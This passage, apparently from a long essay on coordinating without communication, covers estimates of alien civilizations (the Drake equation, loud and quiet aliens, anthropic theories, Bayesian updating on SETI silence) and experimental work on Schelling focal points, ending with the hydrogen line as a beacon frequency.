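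4. Would he choose the same scheme? If he transmits on one frequency and Alice listens on another, both have wasted their effort.

Let p₁ be the probability that the first answer is yes, p₂ the probability that the second is yes given that the first is, and so on. If success is worth G, and trying costs C whether or not it succeeds, Alice should try when

p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · G > C.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the answers are related. A civilization that has built a powerful transmitter has probably thought about who might hear it, so p₃ should be higher than the share of all civilizations that have thought about potential listeners.

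Suppose, using invented numbers, that the year of listening costs 1 unit and success is worth 10,000. Alice puts the four probabilities at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is 0.00015, so her expected gain is 1.5 and listening is just worth the cost. The table changes one probability at a time, also to invented values.

| Question | Alice's estimate | If lower | Expected gain | If higher | Expected gain |
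|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists within reach | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000015 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Can act | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Has inferred others | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Same scheme | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 75 |

When the estimated probability that a partner exists is low, it limits Alice's chance of coordinating more than any other factor, because one defensible estimate can be millions of times smaller than another. When that estimate is high, her chance depends mostly on the choice of scheme, which is also the only factor she can improve, by picking one that a stranger is likely to hit on.

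She does not need to know which value of p₁ is right. If she thinks 0.9 and one in a million are equally likely, she should use their average, about 0.45. The chance that nobody is there is a reason not to try only when it is close to 1.

A harder problem is that Bob is making the same calculation. If he expects Alice not to try, he won't try either, and then she was right not to. Even when each is fairly sure that the other exists, it can be stable for both to try or for neither to try, and the rule does not determine which will happen.

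The gain from cooperating may also shrink as the probability of a partner falls. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) models two types of agent who can each put resources into the other's aims. When returns grow with the square root of the investment, halving each type's belief in the other cuts the gains from cooperating to roughly a quarter, because each side has less reason to invest and less chance of a return.

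### Estimates from the Drake equation

The best-known way to estimate how many civilizations could be in contact is the Drake equation, after the astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R\* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L.

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. R\* is the number of stars formed each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of these planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable. L is how many years a civilization stays detectable. Because N counts only detectable civilizations, it covers Alice's first two questions together.

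People usually estimate the number of civilizations in a galaxy by using a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and that we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilizations in 21% of draws. The average across draws is still 100 civilizations, but much of it comes from a few very crowded galaxies.

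Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real equation, first by recombining the values that other researchers had published for each factor, and then by using their own ranges, of which the range for the origin of life is by far the widest. If life has to begin with a chance assembly of molecules, the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the assembly, so modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate uncertain by a hundred or more orders of magnitude. They also calculated how much various kinds of silence should change the second estimate.

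| Basis of the estimate | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, and 1,000 stars searched without success | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, and nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| Own ranges, and no civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
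| Own ranges, and nobody ever having settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that a civilization would spread through the galaxy and stay. Anyone who doubts this has reason to use an estimate nearer the middle of the table. The choice of estimate can change Alice's decision. If she replaces her first two probabilities with a 48% chance of company, her expected gain is 24 and she should listen, but with a 0.4% chance it is 0.2 and she should not.

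The wide range for the origin of life matters most. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there is still a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. One objection is that chemistry may have shortcuts, such as those that let proteins fold far faster than a random search would allow. Sandberg and colleagues reply that evolution produced those shortcuts, so they could not have helped life to begin. That seems fair, though some other shortcut may have existed.

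### Civilizations that expand

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, ask why humans appeared so early. Suppose evolution must complete n hard steps to produce advanced life, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear long after today.

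Hanson and colleagues argue that civilizations like ours have a deadline to appear, set by the arrival of "loud" civilizations. These expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others like us from arising there, so any civilization in untouched space must have appeared before they reached it. Fitting this model to Earth's history, the current date and the absence of visible aliens, they estimate that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

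A quiet civilization is one that does not expand, does not last or leaves no visible mark, and all others are loud. There must be more than 1,000 quiet civilizations for every loud one before we should expect light from even one quiet civilization to be reaching us now. To expect one active in our galaxy now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, even if each lasts a million years. If humanity is typical, the same ratio gives our odds of ever becoming loud, so a ratio high enough for us to expect neighbors would make our own expansion unlikely. When one of the researchers polled people on Twitter about humanity's chances, the median answer implied about 2.5 quiet civilizations for every loud one.

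Kipping (2026) points out in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that critics have attacked the hard-steps assumption. His model does without it, using only the rate at which expanding civilizations or machines appear, their speed and the earliest date they could set out. At a tenth of the speed of light, with the earliest possible start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced one. So with or without hard steps, either very few galaxies produce such an expansion or we are lucky.

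The assumption that expansion is visible may also be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty-looking sky counts against loud expansion but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that aliens might change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed, in which case we can't use the empty sky to estimate their speed. If loud aliens are visible and expand fast, we still can't see most of them, because any close enough to see would usually have reached us already.

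### Agents beyond every horizon

Even if we are alone in the observable universe, there may be others beyond it. Garriga and Vilenkin argue in *Many worlds in one* that if inflation, a theorized period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, made space infinite, there must be other agents exactly like us. They divide space into regions the size of our observable universe. If there are infinitely many regions and only finitely many histories possible in each, some histories must repeat.

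The argument that our own history repeats also requires the regions to develop independently, as *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* explains. Let q be the chance that a given region has a history identical to ours. The chance that none of M regions does is (1 − q)^M, which approaches zero as M grows, provided q is above zero and the same for every region. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) adds the assumptions that matter is spread similarly everywhere and that space and energy both come in finite steps. Without finite steps, the number of possible histories could be infinite too.

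Alice doesn't need exact duplicates to coordinate, so some of this is stronger than she needs. Ellis and Brundrit argued in 1979 that an infinite, roughly uniform universe should contain regions with histories very similar to ours, without claiming that the number of histories is finite. A finite universe could also contain similar agents, but arguing that it does requires showing that M is large enough compared with 1/q, and nobody knows q.

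An exact duplicate of Alice would have her equipment, her beliefs and her reasons for choosing a scheme, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ would all be close to 1. But no signal will ever pass between Alice and the duplicate, so the duplicate counts as within reach only for a scheme that needs no contact. Even then, G is zero unless Alice cares about what happens in places she can never observe.

### Our own existence as evidence

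The Drake equation predicts the total number of civilizations, so the observed count has to include humanity, as *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) emphasizes. But the existence of life on Earth doesn't show that life arises easily, because we did not pick Earth at random and then check it for life. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, notes that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

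Life began soon after Earth became habitable, but this may also be weak evidence that life is common. In the hard-steps model, among planets that complete every step in time, each hard step takes the same time on average, however hard it is. With six steps and the roughly 5.4 billion years that Earth is habitable, that average is about 0.8 billion years, whether a step would normally take 100 billion or 100 trillion years. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, conclude that the early start is some evidence that life is common where conditions resemble those of the young Earth, but is consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life beginning. Finding a single case of life that arose independently of ours would be much stronger evidence. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*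 (2020) puts the odds at better than 3 to 1 that life is common, provided that conditions like the young Earth's are common, but weakly favors intelligence being rare, at 3 to 2.

Theories of observer selection disagree about whether our existence alone is evidence that the universe has many civilizations. Suppose Alice gives equal odds to a universe with one civilization and a universe with 1,000, and has no other evidence.

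| Theory | How Alice should reason | Odds for 1,000 civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) | As if picked at random from the observers who actually exist | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | A universe with more observers gave her more chances to exist | 1,000 to 1 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) | Somebody, somewhere, has exactly her memories | about 1,000 to 1 |
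| Full indexical conditioning (FIC) | Somebody has her memories, and she was picked from everyone who exists | 1 to 1 |

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) defends the last of these. If each of N civilizations has a tiny chance ε of containing exactly Alice, the chance that she exists is about Nε. The chance of picking her civilization from the N is 1/N. The product of the two is ε, which does not depend on N, so her existence is no evidence about N.

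Each theory has a drawback. Under the SIA, a philosopher would keep betting on a crowded universe despite strong experimental evidence against it. Under the SSA, Alice must choose a reference class, the set of observers she might have been, and her choice can change the result. The SSA also leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. If an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a great many, and you draw number 7, it probably holds ten. By the same reasoning, a human's early place in the order of births suggests that not many more humans will be born. Some philosophers adopt the SIA to cancel this conclusion, but Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for the SIA flawed or inconclusive. Under FIC, Alice must again choose a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does not matter if the class is large enough, but they have yet to prove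 this formally.

The choice of anthropic theory can reverse an estimate. Hanson and colleagues note that the self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible ratio of quiet to loud civilizations in proportion to its size. Someone who initially thought a ratio of ten million was a million times less likely than a ratio of one would think it ten times more likely after applying the SIA.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies the SIA to expanding civilizations. Let α be the rate at which they appear and v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of space they have not yet reached is e^(−αv³s), where s depends on cosmic history, and the expected number visible to us is α(1 − v³)s. Olson starts by giving every order of magnitude of α equal weight. The SIA then favors a high α, since more expanding civilizations should mean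 more at our stage, but too high an α would leave little free space for us to have appeared in. When Olson averages over α, s cancels, and the chance that we can see at least one such civilization is 1 − v³, or 87.5% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine tenths.

Getting such a simple answer from almost no data is suspicious, and Olson agrees, calling the SIA the weakest part of the argument. Alice would be unwise to base an expensive project on it. But she also has to guess what Bob believes. If he accepts the SIA, he will be more confident that somebody is out there, so p₃ depends partly on which theory he finds convincing.

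### Learning from a failed search

Suppose Alice listens for her year and hears nothing. By Bayes' rule, she should reduce the probability of each possibility according to how strongly it predicted that she would hear something. Let e be the probability that Bob exists and can act, s the probability that he uses the scheme she searched if he does, and d the probability that her search would then have found him. After a failure,

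P(Bob exists and uses the searched scheme) = es(1 − d) / (1 − esd).

With invented values of e = 0.5, s = 0.1 and d = 0.9, her beliefs change as follows:

| Possibility | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does not exist or cannot act | 50% | 52.4% |
| Bob uses the searched scheme | 5% | 0.5% |
| Bob uses another scheme | 45% | 47.1% |

Alice's search has nearly ruled out a Bob who uses that scheme, but the probability she gives to Bob existing falls only from 50% to 47.6%. The odds between no Bob and a Bob who uses another scheme stay at 50 to 45, because she would expect silence in either case. If she tries again, she should change her scheme. Given that Bob exists, the chance that he uses the first scheme has dropped from 10% to 1.1%, while the chance that he uses a scheme she had put at 5% has risen to 5.5%.

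Astronomers face the same ambiguity when they detect no signal, because many transmitters that rarely match the search would explain the silence as well as few transmitters would. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) applies Bayes' rule jointly to the fraction of planetary systems with radio technology and the probability that a signal is strong enough to detect and falls within the frequencies and times observed.

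Distance also makes it harder to judge whether a partner exists. Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, consider a survey of the whole sky. If an average of k signals cross Earth and the survey can detect a fraction π of them, the chance that it detects none is e^(−πk). A survey that can detect one signal in a thousand therefore has a 90% chance of finding nothing even when k is 100. On fairly neutral starting assumptions, finding no signal from within about 1,000 light years still leaves a probability of more than 10% that over 100 signals as powerful as the Arecibo radar's are arriving from farther away. To reasonably rule out such transmitters, astronomers would have to search out to about 40,000 light years, with detectors thousands of times as sensitive as those in use when Grimaldi and Marcy wrote.

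Repeating a search reduces independent errors but not an error shared by every observation. If Alice has an independent chance of missing the signal from each star, observing many stars makes it unlikely that she will miss them all. But suppose there is a 20% chance that every civilization uses some method she has not thought of. Sandberg and colleagues' treatment of systematic failure implies that she then has at least a 20% chance of detecting nothing, even if the galaxy is full of transmitters. Finding nothing can therefore lower her odds that somebody is there by at most a factor of five, however many stars she checks. If she starts at a probability of 50%, she can never get below about 17% without searching in a different way.

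## Choosing the same option through focal points

When several options would serve equally well, Alice has to pick the one that Bob will expect her to pick. Agents converge on such an option, called a focal point, because each expects the others to find it prominent.

### Schelling's questions

The economist Schelling (1980) developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City on a given day, without having agreed on a place or an hour and with no way to communicate. The other person had the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

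Some of his other questions, with the answers he reported, were these:

| Task | Most common answer | Share who gave it | Chance that two random picks match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 50% |
| Check one of 16 squares in a grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 | 6% |
| Divide $100 into piles A and B | $50 in each | 36 of 41 | about 1%, in whole dollars |
| Vote for one of five candidates, with a reward for backing the winner | The leader on the first ballot | 20 of 22 | 20% |
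| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 | close to 0 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | about two in five | close to 0 |

In the voting question, the leader was ahead by 29 votes to 28. Schelling also tried a version with the top two tied at 28, to show how hard it is to coordinate without a leader. But 16 of 18 people voted for the same candidate, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

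Schelling called his sample unscientific, and it was small, but the matches in several questions are far too frequent to be luck. He thought prominence and uniqueness make an option focal. He tested uniqueness with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met. The four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. When a map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

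### A procedure and a formula

Schelling thought that finding a focal point takes imagination as much as logic, so no procedure can guarantee success. His examples do suggest three steps:

1. List the options as the other agent would describe them. If Alice's radio numbers its channels from 0 and Bob's numbers them from 1, "channel 1" means a different frequency to each of them.
2. Find a rule that singles out one option. "Go to a house" is a poor rule on a map with three similar houses, because two people who follow it meet only one time in three.
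3. Check that the other agent would expect you to use that rule. In Schelling's example, a mathematician lost in an irregularly shaped area might think of its center of gravity, but should go there only if the partner would think of it too.

Suppose Alice and Bob must choose the same radio channel, from 1 to 100, without communicating. "The middle channel" doesn't identify a single channel, because 50 and 51 are equally close to the middle. "The lucky channel" might mean 7 to one of them and 8 to the other. "The lowest" and "the highest" each identify one channel, so Alice has to consider which rule Bob would expect. People usually count upwards from 1, which favors the lowest.

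We can compare such a choice with picking at random. If two agents choose independently, and each picks option i with probability p_i, the chance that both pick option i is p_i². Adding this up over all the options gives

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_n².

If all n options are equally likely, this is n times 1/n², or 1/n, which serves as the baseline.

Now suppose, using invented figures, that people like Alice and Bob choose channel 1 half the time, channel 100 a fifth of the time, and channels 7 and 50 a tenth of the time each. The remaining tenth is spread evenly over the other 96 channels. Two such people match with probability

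0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 31%.

If Alice knows these figures, she can do better by always choosing channel 1, which matches Bob half the time. If Bob knows them too and reasons the same way, their choices always match.

The sum of the squares also equals 1/n plus the sum of (p_i − 1/n)². Two agents who share the same uneven probabilities therefore match more often than the baseline, but agents whose probabilities differ can match less often. If Alice chooses heads 90% of the time and Bob chooses tails 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time, compared with 50% if they both tossed fair coins.

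A focal point also has to be stronger when more agents need to match. Two people from Schelling's heads-or-tails sample would match about 76% of the time, but ten would all match only about 21% of the time.

### How an option becomes focal

None of this explains why a rational agent should care that an option is prominent, since prominence does not change the payoffs.

One answer is that some people don't think about the other player and simply pick whatever appeals to them. An option that appeals to many such people has primary salience. A player who expects others to pick this way will choose the option with the most primary salience, which gives that option secondary salience. In **level-k reasoning**, players who just pick are at level 0, those who respond to them are at level 1, those who respond to level 1 are at level 2, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theories are similar, except that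 a player can expect others to be a mixture of lower levels.

This reasoning can turn a slight preference into near-perfect agreement. Suppose 15% of level-0 players like channel 7 and no other channel appeals to more than 5%. Level-1 players should all choose 7 because it gives them the best chance of a match. Level-2 players expect this and also choose 7, as do players at every higher level. The theory therefore predicts that people trying to coordinate will choose whatever they think others would pick if they weren't trying to coordinate.

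**Team reasoning** starts from a different question. Instead of asking what she should do given what Bob will probably do, Alice asks what the two of them should do, and then does her part. She looks for a rule that would serve both of them best if both followed it. The case for this theory often rests on a game called Hi-Lo:

| Hi-Lo | Bob: High | Bob: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
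| **Alice: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone would choose High. But both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, because if Bob chooses Low, Alice should too. She should choose High only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Bob will, and she can't work out from the payoffs alone whether there is. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) point out in *Explaining strategic coordination* that people generally manage to coordinate on the best outcome in games like this, although orthodox game theory gives them no reason to.

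Team reasoning does give a reason, since both choosing High is plainly the best plan for the pair. Level-k reasoning reaches the same choice by another route. A level-1 player who thinks that Bob picks at random expects 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, and so chooses High, as do all higher levels. This works, but it seems a strange explanation of something so obvious, because it requires somebody to believe that Bob might well choose Low. (A third route, in which each player expects the other to choose as it does, belongs with the treatment of choices as evidence.)

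In his theory of **variable frames**, the economist Michael Bacharach proposed that what players can choose depends on which descriptions of their options come to mind. Suppose Alice and Bob must pick the same bottle from a table with two green bottles and eight brown ones. If they notice only color, their options are to pick a green bottle or a brown one. They match half the time if both pick green and one time in eight if both pick brown, so both should pick green.

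Now suppose one of the brown bottles has a slightly crooked label, and a share v of people notice it. If everyone who notices the label picks that bottle, Alice matches with probability v by picking it too. If everyone picks a green bottle, she matches with probability one half. So the bottle with the crooked label is the better choice only if more than half of people notice the label. The theory predicts that people will look for something rare that others are likely to notice.

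The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), emphasized precedent, which leads people to repeat what worked before. If Alice and Bob happened to match on channel 40 last month, channel 40 stands out this month, even if they had no good reason for first choosing it. Lewis defined a convention, such as driving on the right, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and want to follow it if others do, where all this is common knowledge.

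Precedent can be ambiguous, however. If Alice and Bob matched on 40 and then on 41, one of them might repeat 41 while the other continues to 42. Agents also can't rely on precedent unless they eventually learn whether they matched. People on Earth and Mars could build up a convention by comparing their choices later, even if they had to make each choice before a message could arrive.

### Tests of the theories

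Level-k reasoning and team reasoning often lead to the same choice, so an experiment has to use cases where they differ. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) measure primary and secondary salience separately. They first ask participants to pick any option they like, which measures primary salience. They then pay the same participants for correctly guessing what somebody else picked, which measures secondary salience. Other participants try to coordinate. If level-k reasoning is right, the coordinators should choose roughly what the guessers guess. If the coordinators mostly choose a different option that an obvious rule singles out, team reasoning is more plausible.

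In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared team reasoning with level-k reasoning in two experiments and got opposite results. In the Netherlands, one list consisted of Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim, the only one that is not a capital. Only 17% of guesses were for Mannheim, but 44% of the people trying to coordinate chose it, which suggests team reasoning. In England, where a similar list contained Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome and Calais, 51% of guesses and 61% of attempts to coordinate were for Paris, as level-k reasoning predicts.

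Both groups did well because most people within each group reasoned the same way. If a Dutch participant had been paired with an English one and given the same list, one might have looked for the odd town out while the other chose the most famous city. So whether agents use the same kind of reasoning may matter more than which kind they use.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less impressed by people's skill at coordinating. They gave undergraduates in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. Each student shuffled the cards before looking at them, so nobody could use their order to coordinate. In one version, a pair of students won $5 each if they chose the same card. In another, they won $5 if both picked the card that an earlier participant had judged different from the others. The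 table gives the share who chose the city in each version, and the chance that two students chose the same card.

| Cards | Chose the city when coordinating | Chance of a match | Chose the city when looking for the odd one out | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% | 76% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% | 65% |
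| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% | 94% | 89% |

Most students coordinated by choosing the city when the options were two obscure presidents and a less famous city, but they did no better than chance with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai. The version that asked them to find the odd one out shows that they could easily see it was the city. But with famous names, they tried to guess which one others would find most prominent, and there was no clear answer because all three were prominent.

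A single student who understood this could have done little about it, because the others' choices were spread almost evenly and choosing Shanghai would have matched only 38% of the time. The rule "choose the odd one out" works well only when people expect others to use it, so the students failed at the third step of the procedure rather than the second.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich found the same pattern with photographs of three women and a man. When nobody pictured was famous, 57% of the students trying to coordinate chose the man, but when all four were celebrities, 35% did. With three famous women and an unknown man, 25% chose him, the rate expected from random choice.

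This last result is hard to explain with Bacharach's theory. He assumes that people often think of "choose somebody famous" but not usually of "choose somebody who isn't famous". They should still notice that there is only one man. If everyone chose him, they would match every time, whereas if everyone chose a famous woman at random, they would match one time in three. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the man, but most did not.

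The evidence so far does not favor one theory in all cases. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that people use team reasoning when nothing in the list is prominent and tend to rely on salience when something is. That fits their own results and the English ones, but the Dutch participants who chose Mannheim passed over four capital cities. For an agent choosing between schemes, a single famous option is a good choice, but two or three can split everyone's choices and distract them from a rule that would have worked.

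### When the agents prefer different options

In all the games so far, except Hi-Lo, Alice and Bob have not cared which option they matched on. Schelling also asked people about a game in which the two players prefer different options. A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the prizes are reversed if both choose tails. They get nothing if they choose differently. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's position, although B would have preferred to match on tails.

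If we pair these people at random, they match about 58% of the time. The A's earn an average of $1.66 and the B's earn $1.25. Two players who tossed coins would also average $1.25 each, so on these figures the focal point helped the A's but not the B's. It still made sense for each B to choose heads, given what the A's were doing.

People coordinated more often when they could use a stronger convention, alphabetical order. In another question, three people with the letters A, B and C each had to write the letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the person whose letter came first got $3, the second got $2 and the third got $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC, so a randomly chosen A, B and C would all have written it about 55% of the time. If each had picked an order at random, all three would have matched about 3% of the time. ABC paid the C's the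 least, but they had no better order that they could expect the others to guess.

Later experiments make these results look optimistic. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that people often coordinated on a salient label when the prizes were equal, but that even a tiny difference in the prizes removed much of the effect. One game, described in the web appendix, involved Chicago skyscrapers. Participants were asked to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, in a version with either equal or unequal prizes.

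The researchers suggest that level-k reasoning could explain why a few cents can matter so much, even though both players get nothing if they fail to match. For example, suppose option X has the more prominent label. If both choose X, Alice gets $5 and Bob gets $5.10. If both choose Y, the amounts are swapped.

Assume that level-0 players now ignore the labels and choose their own favorite 70% of the time. The other levels then reason as follows:

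| Player | What she or he expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at level 1 | Bob will probably choose X, his favorite | X |
| Bob at level 1 | Alice will probably choose Y, her favorite | Y |
| Alice at level 2 | Bob will give way and choose Y | Y |
| Bob at level 2 | Alice will give way and choose X | X |

Two level-1 players fail to match because each gives way to the other, and two level-2 players fail because each expects the other to give way. Two players match only if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If 70% of players are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, pairs match 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing coins. With equal prizes, level-0 players would have followed the label, and everyone above them would have chosen X.

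The kind of mistake should also change as the difference grows. If Alice's favorite, Y, paid her $12 and X still paid $5, a level-1 Alice would choose Y even though she expected Bob to choose X 70% of the time, because a 30% chance of $12 is worth slightly more than a 70% chance of $5. This broadly fits the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, in which the failures varied with the size of the difference in complicated ways.

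Larger prizes do not solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes and found that people coordinated on the prominent label more often as the stakes rose, but only if both players received the same prize. With unequal prizes the stakes made no difference, and the players did about as well as level-k reasoning or the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts. (In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other is equally willing to choose either option. In the X and Y example, that would give a match about half the time.)

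These controlled results deserve more weight than Schelling's informal ones, though they do not contradict everything he found. The alphabet probably gives a much clearer signal than the name of a building. Even so, Alice should be cautious about relying on a focal point if she and Bob prefer different options and each knows the other's preference.

If only one person knows where the other is, that can determine where they meet. In a version of the parachute problem, A knew where B had landed, but B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most B's stayed where they were, and nearly all the A's walked the whole way to meet them. B could not have gone to meet A, so the only sensible plan was for A to walk to B.

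A one-way message can have the same effect. Schelling imagined a parachutist who announces his position and says that he can transmit but not receive and will wait there, so his partner has to go to him. Distant agents are in a similar position when they have time for a message but not a reply before they must decide, so whoever sends the message can usually choose the option. If both send one at the same time, they may be no better off.

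A conversation can help people coordinate even if it ends before they agree. In another of Schelling's questions, two players had to choose the same letter from a list of five, but the organizers cut off communication after one player proposed R. Five of 8 proposers and 8 of 9 recipients then chose R, although the recipients had not agreed to it and might have preferred another letter. Once one player had proposed R, neither had a reason to expect the other to choose a different letter.

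### What the participants had in common

Schelling expected focal points to depend on the time, the place and the people involved. Grand Central is an example. He told the Richmond Fed in an interview that many of his original respondents were Yale students in the 1950s, when most male and female students in New England attended separate colleges. Couples often met in New York, where all their trains arrived at Grand Central, so they met at the information desk. When he asked students the same question decades later, they almost never gave that answer.

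The station was still there, but it no longer mattered to students in the same way. To discover this, Alice would have needed to know how Bob spent his weekends, because she could not have worked it out from a map of New York, however carefully she reasoned.

People can misjudge each other even within one group. Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked students at the same university which presidents and cities were prominent, then asked them to predict another student's answers. The students usually expected agreement on the famous names, but about a quarter of the time they expected disagreement over Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin.

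Other answers that seem obvious also depend on what people have learned. When Schelling asked for an amount of money, 38 of 41 people named a power of ten. That is a natural choice for people who write numbers in base ten, but $1,000,000 would not look round to somebody who counted in base eight. The upper left square is where readers of English begin a page, and ABC is an obvious order only to people who know the alphabet.

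The experiments therefore show that people who share a language, a number system and much of their education can coordinate far better than chance. Because all the participants had these things in common, the results don't show how well strangers with none of them in common would coordinate. A high match rate in San Diego could come from a general ability to find unique options, from years of the same schools and films, or from both. To separate the two, researchers would have to pair people from very different backgrounds and offer them options that neither had seen before.

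## Finding focal points without a shared culture

Alice and Bob may live around different stars and share no language, history or number system. But they are subject to the same physical laws, can prove the same theorems and, if they are close enough, can see many of the same objects in the sky. An option that stands out to both of them has to come from one of these three sources.

Astronomers have worked on this problem in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), where they look for signs of non-human technology. Focal points matter there only for beacons, because a civilization whose transmissions merely leak into space isn't trying to match anyone's choice. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines beacons as signals that one technological species designs for another to notice and recognize.

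People trying to meet in New York without communicating, as in Schelling's problem, rely on shared knowledge that strangers to their culture would lack. In 2006 an American television program sent teams to look for each other in the city, and they met within hours, on the observation deck of the Empire State Building and in Times Square. Everyone on the teams already knew these places were famous. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, points out that we can be sure of having very little in common with an alien species.

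### The hydrogen line

Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, imagined an older civilization that had long expected scientists to appear near the Sun. They assumed that it would want to make its signal easy to find, and worked out which channel it would use:

1. As far as anyone knew, only electromagnetic waves, such as light and radio, could practically carry a signal across the galaxy without blurring its direction and timing.
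2. Planetary atmospheres probably absorb the lowest radio frequencies and much of the range above 30,000 MHz. Signals near visible light would take great power or complicated equipment. That leaves a wide band of radio frequencies.
3. One frequency in this band stands out in nature. Hydrogen, the most common element, emits radio waves at 1,420 MHz, a wavelength of 21 cm, and every observer in the universe must know of this line.
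4. Radio astronomers anywhere would build sensitive receivers for the line early on, and the senders would expect them to.

Wright notes that Schelling cited this choice a year later as an example of a focal point between worlds. Unlike most of Schelling's examples, the hydrogen line does not depend on anyone's culture or units. Bob will have another name for 1,420 MHz, but if he tunes his transmitter to the hydrogen line, he and Alice will be at nearly the same frequency.

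Alice and the sender will not be at exactly the same frequency, because the motion of their planets shifts the signal. Cocconi and Morrison allowed for about 300 kHz in either direction. Breakthrough Listen, a large modern search, uses channels 2.7 Hz wide, which would give Alice about 220,000 to check. Near the plane of the Milky Way, natural hydrogen emission is strong enough to interfere with a beacon, so Cocconi and Morrison expected the sender to move to the edge of the hydrogen line, and Alice would have to guess how far.

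Other astronomers have suggested multiplying the frequency by a number such as π, so that nobody could mistake the beacon for a natural source. Multiplying by π would put it at 4,462 MHz, and doubling would put it at 2,841 MHz.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Cocconi and Morrison supported it by citing the instruments that existed on Earth in 1959. Bob's astronomers may have started with a different kind of telescope, in which case they could know the hydrogen line well without thinking of it as the obvious frequency for a signal.

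### Frequencies built from the Planck units

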